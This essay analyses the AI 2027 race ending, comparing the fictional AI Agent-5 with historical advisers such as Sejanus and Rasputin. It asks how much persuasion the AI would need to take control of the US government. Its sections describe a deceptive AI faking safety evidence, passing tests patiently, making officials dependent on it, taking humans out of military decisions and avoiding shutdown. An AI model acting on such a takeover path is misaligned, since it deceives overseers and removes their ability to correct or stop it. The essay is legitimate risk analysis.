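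In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team proposes the dictator's solution. It wants to bring back Agent-3 and have it design a system that is transparent and trustworthy, "even if less capable". In the slowdown ending, the company does roughly this with Safer-1, which at first speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. OpenBrain gives up most of its speed for a system in which it can see any plotting, and that choice is easier to defend once the researchers have caught Agent-4 lying.

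### Advisers whom history forgets

Eight cases of dangerous advisers are weak evidence of how often advisers are dangerous, because people write far more books about Rasputin than about competent ministers who gave good advice and accepted it when they lost an argument.

Suppose 1,000 very powerful advisers have served rulers, and 50 of them took control. If historians remember 80% of the 50 but only 4% of the other 950, a reader will come across 40 who took control and 38 who didn't. About half of the remembered advisers will have taken control, although only one in 20 of all the advisers did.

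The table has the same problem. Six of the eight advisers controlled appointments, but so do many loyal chief ministers. To learn whether this power leads to capture, one would have to compare how common it was among advisers who took control and among those who didn't. Marcus Agrippa was Augustus's best general, closest friend and son-in-law, and never turned on him. Champlin thinks Sejanus may have modelled his image on Agrippa. A Roman comparing the two men on 17 October 31 would have had trouble telling which kind of adviser Sejanus was.

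Historians also have trouble judging Sejanus. *My Sejanus* (Humanities, 2010) explains that they disagree about whether he was plotting against Tiberius at all, and that nobody will ever know for sure why Tiberius destroyed him. Almost everything written about Sejanus comes from people who knew how he ended, and Champlin shows how this distorts the record. In his account of the year 23, Tacitus describes Sejanus being worshipped across the empire, although this probably began about seven years later. Moving these late honours to earlier in his career makes Sejanus look dangerous from the start.

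Some advisers may also have gained control without anyone recording it. If Choi had wiped her tablet, Park might have finished her term, and historians would have treated her as an ordinary president. The most successful hidden advisers are missing from the evidence, as are the loyal ones. It is hard to say which omission is larger, though loyal advisers must surely be much more numerous.

The cases in which a ruler fully lost control are also a poor match for a government in which hundreds of people hold some power. Zhao Gao had to manage one frightened young man, while Agent-5 has to keep a president, a Cabinet, generals and congressional leaders content at the same time. None of the eight advisers did anything on that scale without soldiers or family ties.

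### Which of their weaknesses Agent-5 shares

In December 2027 Agent-5 acts with authority that other people can take back, the same weakness that destroyed Sejanus and Struensee. A single order could end its influence, as a letter ended Sejanus's. Agent-5 commands no force, while humans have nuclear weapons and a general lead in physical power.

That letter worked because Tiberius prepared it out of Sejanus's sight. He appointed a new commander in secret and used Rome's night watch instead of the Guard. His sister-in-law Antonia may also have warned him. The ancient historian Josephus reports that she sent word by a trusted slave. A president who wanted to act against Agent-5 in the same way would need paper, couriers and technicians who kept away from it, and a way to cut off its power supply that it didn't manage. He could probably have found all of these in 2027. He would also need a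 well-informed person who could warn him without the message passing through Agent-5.

Sejanus, who advised the Roman emperor Tiberius, commanded about 10,000 guards, but they did nothing to save him when Tiberius turned against him. Macro, his replacement, had won them over by promising them rewards. After 2028 Agent-5 is much safer than Sejanus was, because a rival can't bribe the weapons it controls.

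Monarchs often protected themselves by choosing a servant who could never replace them. *Sejanus as Partner in Power* gives the examples of priests in France and eunuchs in Byzantium. Such a servant's own position was insecure. Sejanus couldn't inherit the throne, so the nobles could look forward to his fall whenever an heir took over. An AI adviser meets the monarchs' standard because nobody can elect it president, but it could still control a president, as the Fujiwara controlled Japan's emperors without taking the throne. Unlike Sejanus, Agent-5 faces no heir waiting to dismiss it, and the next president will probably use it too.

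Agent-5 also doesn't die or get tired. By 1642 Richelieu was so ill that men carried him across France in a litter, and his enemies could plan for his death. The mayors and the Fujiwara passed power down through their families so that it outlasted any one member, but they risked an heir being stupid or, for the Fujiwara, a daughter having no sons. Grimoald's relatives waited nearly a hundred years for their second chance at the crown. Agent-5 does about a century's worth of thinking in the first half of 2028, and all of its copies still have the same goals at the end.

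Perhaps Agent-5's greatest advantage is that it serves every faction. Struensee's enemies gathered around the king's stepmother and Park's opponents sat in parliament, and neither group gained anything from the adviser it wanted to remove. By mid-2028, however, most of the people who could organise against Agent-5 depend on it.

Serving everyone exposes Agent-5 to a risk that an ordinary favourite didn't face. Tiberius might not have cared if Sejanus lied to a senator, but if someone could prove that Agent-5 had lied to the defence secretary about its own safety, the President, the generals and the leaders of Congress would all have the same reason to stop trusting it at the same time.

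## Whether the plot needs persuasion beyond human ability

Of the eight historical advisers, only Rasputin owed his control mainly to unusual persuasive skill. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think Agent-5 could also gain control without it. They decline to claim, in an appendix to *AI 2027*, that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything. They aren't sure it could talk a typical person into betraying his country, so nobody in the story does that.

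Agent-5 uses ordinary office politics and lobbying, and is very good at both. AI 2027 says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were "only as good at politics, lobbying, strategy, charisma, etc. as a typical corporate lobbyist". Many important people already believe it is trustworthy, so it only has to reinforce that belief. It also gives better advice than any human lobbyist and reacts to events faster. Meanwhile, officials are preoccupied with the opposition party, voters, jobs and China.

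Taken literally, the claim goes too far, because its list includes strategy. In 2028 Agent-5 beats every human strategist in wargames, which helps it gain influence with the generals. The claim is more believable if it describes an adviser that has a lobbyist's people skills but is superintelligent at everything else.

### The AI-box games

For stronger kinds of persuasion, the appendix cites the AI-box experiment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised it in 2002 for people who were sure they would never let a dangerous AI out of a sealed computer. One player acts as the AI and the other as its gatekeeper. They chat by text for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper wins if he doesn't agree to let the AI out. He can be as illogical as he likes. The AI player can't offer real bribes or make real threats.

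Yudkowsky won the first two games, for stakes of $10 and $20. *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports that he later played three more, winning one and losing two. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes how another player, Tuxedage, won once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper. Tuxedage knew of only one person besides Yudkowsky and himself who had won as the AI, and he thinks gatekeepers should win by default. Gatekeepers have lost other games since, including the one in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

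These games show that a few people gave in after expecting not to. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Players usually keep their conversations secret, so nobody else can tell what changed the gatekeepers' minds. Most of the gatekeepers seem to have come from a small community that takes unusual arguments about AI seriously. Releasing a pretend AI also harms nobody.

The gatekeeper is harder to persuade than the officials in the race ending in one way, because he knows the AI is trying to get out. He is easier to persuade in other ways, partly because he decides alone and can't consult friends during the game. The AI player also announces the results of any test, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that it works, whereas Agent-5 has to produce cures that work on real patients.

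After thinking it over, the gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage no longer stood by his decision. He compared his state of mind during the game to a phase. A temporary state of mind was enough for him to lose because he only had to agree once, but Agent-5 needs officials to keep agreeing for about a year.

### What ordinary lobbyists achieve

Lobbyists who want to change a policy usually fail. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington. Four years later, policy hadn't changed on about 60% of them. Having more money did little to predict which side would win.

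This helps Agent-5 at first. In November 2027 it wants OpenBrain to keep building and the President to keep refusing a pause, which is what they are already doing. A typical lobbyist would expect to succeed at this.

In 2028 Agent-5 has to get the government to waive rules in the special economic zones, let it into the armed forces, remove humans from military decisions and pay displaced workers generously. If each change had an independent 40% chance of happening within four years, all four would happen about 3% of the time. The real chance would be higher, since fear of China makes several of the changes more likely at once. But a typical lobbyist would still be lucky to get all four in a year.

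Much of what lobbyists sell is access to people they know. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the revenue the lobbyists brought in fell by 24%. They knew as much about policy as before and were presumably just as charming, but they had lost their connection to a sitting senator. Revenue isn't the same as influence, but clients would be unlikely to pay so much for connections they thought were useless.

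Agent-5 has no old friends in government in December 2027, but officials start choosing to talk to it for hours a day, which is more useful to it than old friendships would be. It also has far more time for them than any lobbying firm, because OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of it, or about 750 for each member of Congress.

The research that fits Agent-5 best is *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff. They argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, political intelligence and drafting that the legislators' own staff don't have time for. A senator who cares about both farming and missile defence might spend more time on missile defence if a lobbyist had already written the bill, even though her beliefs hadn't changed.

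Such help might even distract an opponent. Suppose a hearing on Agent-5 and a flood-defence bill would each take a senator's staff 100 hours. With Agent-5's help, the bill takes only five. Holding the hearing now means giving up 20 such bills instead of one. She may keep putting the hearing off even if she still distrusts Agent-5.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

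They doubt AI forecasters because they think much of world politics depends on chance and people are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique published in 2026, replies that people can't tell where that limit is. It gives the example of predicting protein shapes, where humans had stalled at about 40% accuracy before an AI system reached about 90%.

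The limit on forecasting accuracy probably varies between questions. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander suggests that chance matters a lot in a sports match but very little in whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. Someone who understood AI and economics well enough could know almost everything relevant to the second question.

Results since then count against the forecasting prediction but don't quite refute it. The critique cites a projection that AI would match superforecasters by mid-2027, but the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that it probably already had. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts developers' claims that their systems already beat the best humans, partly because of profits on prediction markets. But matching the best humans falls short of meaningfully outperforming them, and trading profits can be luck.

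The persuasion prediction has held up better. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, but each participant gave away at most £1. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. The critique also cites suicides linked to chatbots and a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II after talking to one. These cases don't show that AI is better than a trained human at persuading people to harm themselves.

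Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, the race ending could still happen. The officials think using Agent-5 serves their interests because they expect it to help them beat China and make their jobs easier. Using it works against their interests only because they are wrong about its goals. Agent-5 therefore only has to mislead them, as a fraudster does by making a bad investment look good, and doesn't have to persuade them to harm themselves knowingly.

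Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to test AI systems on less critical tasks before trusting them with consequential decisions. Such tests would catch a careless system, but Agent-5 is patient enough to pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can deal with. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their views that control without alignment is enough and that advanced AI will spread slowly.

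The two sides may disagree less about how much people will defer to AI. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan has described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI.

### How much persuasion each step needs

The table gives a rough judgement of the lowest level of people skills an adviser would need for each step. The three levels are skills like a typical lobbyist's, skills like the best human advisers', and skills beyond any human's.

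| Step | People skills needed | What else Agent-5 needs |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the Committee's trust | Typical lobbyist | Faked safety evidence that experts can't see through |
| Gaining access to officials | Typical lobbyist | Secure versions ready within weeks |
| Having advice almost always accepted | Superb human adviser | Far better judgement than any human's |
| Taking humans out of military decisions | Superb human adviser | Superior weapons and strategy |
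| Getting officials to ignore critics | Typical lobbyist | No visible disasters |
| Calming Congress by the end of December 2027 | Possibly superhuman | A crisis or more time, if its persuasion is only human-level |

Agent-5 starts with six votes on the Committee, a majority that human executives won in October. Existing support can matter more than skill at persuasion. Suppose a persuader needs six of ten votes and has a 20% chance of converting each member who disagrees. If nobody agrees with him at first, he succeeds about 0.6% of the time. If five members already agree, he succeeds 67% of the time. A much better persuader, with a 50% chance of converting each member, would succeed only 38% of the time if he started with no allies.

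By November, the Committee has let Agent-5 lobby the government and work with the military. Agent-5 is the best employee anyone has ever had, so it needs little persuasion to gain access to officials. Real officials have bought much weaker AI systems from ordinary salespeople. Preparing secure versions for classified work within weeks is harder, but that takes engineering and paperwork more than persuasion.

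For officials to accept nearly all its advice, Agent-5 needs more than a lobbyist's people skills, because officials know that a lobbyist works for someone else and discount what he tells them. It needs the manner of a trusted chief of staff who knows when to press a point and when to drop it. Some humans, such as Richelieu, have had this skill, but no human could give hundreds of officials at once advice good enough to deserve acceptance on almost every subject.

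Human advisers have often persuaded governments that an enemy was better armed than it was. In the late 1950s, many American leaders believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles, when the United States was ahead. Agent-5 has an easier case to make, because in the scenario China really is building new weapons.

Persuading generals to give up control is harder, because their careers and military tradition both depend on human command. American policy also calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. A superb human adviser might still succeed by showing that forces waiting for human approval lose to forces that don't. If Agent-5 won every wargame by acting without approval, the generals would be persuaded mostly by those results. Some officials would also need little convincing, since the Pentagon refused in 2026 to let Anthropic rule out fully autonomous weapons.

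For decades, tobacco companies kept many people doubting that smoking causes cancer, even though the evidence against cigarettes was much stronger than the evidence against Agent-5. So ordinary lobbyists could probably get officials to ignore Agent-5's critics.

Winning the critics over would take more skill. In *AI 2027*, many suspicious people mellow after long conversations with Agent-5, which is the part of the story that sounds most like superhuman persuasion. Experiments give this some support. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over humans in persuasion was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to a policy and 3.7 points among those who began fairly supportive, though the supporters also had less room to move. But the plot doesn't need the critics to mellow, because if officials ignore them, they can stay suspicious until 2030 without changing anything.

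### From subpoenas to daily reliance in two months

In October 2027, Congress is issuing subpoenas. OpenBrain doesn't deploy Agent-5 until November, yet by the end of December congressional leaders are talking to it for hours a day.

It is easier to believe that officials would use Agent-5 every day than that using it would change their politics. If an official gives Agent-5 five small tasks a day for 20 working days, she sees 100 results before the new year. That is enough to convince her that it is an outstanding assistant, but she could still want OpenBrain investigated. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials only after a few months.

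Even so, such heavy use would differ sharply from how people adopted earlier AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of American adults in August 2024, which found that 40% used generative AI but that its use made up at most 3.5% of work hours. An official who talked to Agent-5 for three hours of a ten-hour day would spend 30% of her day on it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the survey probably missed some of the heaviest users, and that adoption is slow because of institutions rather than AI. Both points are reasonable, but the race ending still requires those institutions to change by December.

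Most of the hostile legislators don't have access to Agent-5 in December, and neither do the voters who were furious in October, so being more persuasive in conversation wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Agent-5 can reach both groups only indirectly, through their leaders or through the software it designs for the media and others.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI. If 20 leading opponents in Congress did get access to Agent-5 and it converted the same share, about ten would still be hostile, and any of them could hold a press conference. To quiet nearly all 20 in a month, Agent-5 would need to be far more persuasive than the AI in those experiments, and it would be trying to persuade politicians who had publicly promised to stop it.

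A crisis could make the sudden change believable without superhuman persuasion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 90% in about two weeks, and he signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks. The race ending has no such crisis in November or December. If it included a Chinese cyberattack that blacked out an American city, human politicians could probably end the hearings on their own.

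Agent-5 is patient and could also take longer, which would make each step of the plot easier to believe. A superb human-level adviser might take 18 months to win over the people Agent-5 wins over in two months. But humans could still shut Agent-5 down during that time. If it had a 3% chance of being exposed each month, its chance of staying hidden would be about 69% over 12 months and about 48% over 24.

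AI 2027 is mostly right that Agent-5 doesn't need to be unusually persuasive, but that claim doesn't fit its timetable. Without superhuman persuasion or a crisis, Congress would probably still be holding angry hearings well into 2028. The plot could still work with those hearings, but Agent-5 would probably get its factories later.

### Competence without charm, and charm without competence

If Agent-5 were superhuman at everything except dealing with people, and no better at that than a typical lobbyist, it could still fake its safety tests, design better weapons and run the economy. Officials might find it dull and spend less time with it, but they would keep asking for its advice because their rivals did. It would probably gain power more slowly, and some officials would resist longer.

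An AI that was the most persuasive speaker in history but no better than an ordinary graduate at everything else might win some votes, and officials would enjoy talking to it. But it couldn't build a fake mind-reading tool that fooled OpenBrain's researchers. Officials would lose patience once its power plants failed and its forecasts turned out wrong, and by the end of 2028 it would have no robot factories to protect it from them.

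The race ending clearly needs superhuman competence, while superhuman persuasion mainly speeds it up. The two are hard to separate completely because an adviser who knows more can also argue better. AI's lead over the debaters, for example, seems to have come largely from how fast it could supply facts.
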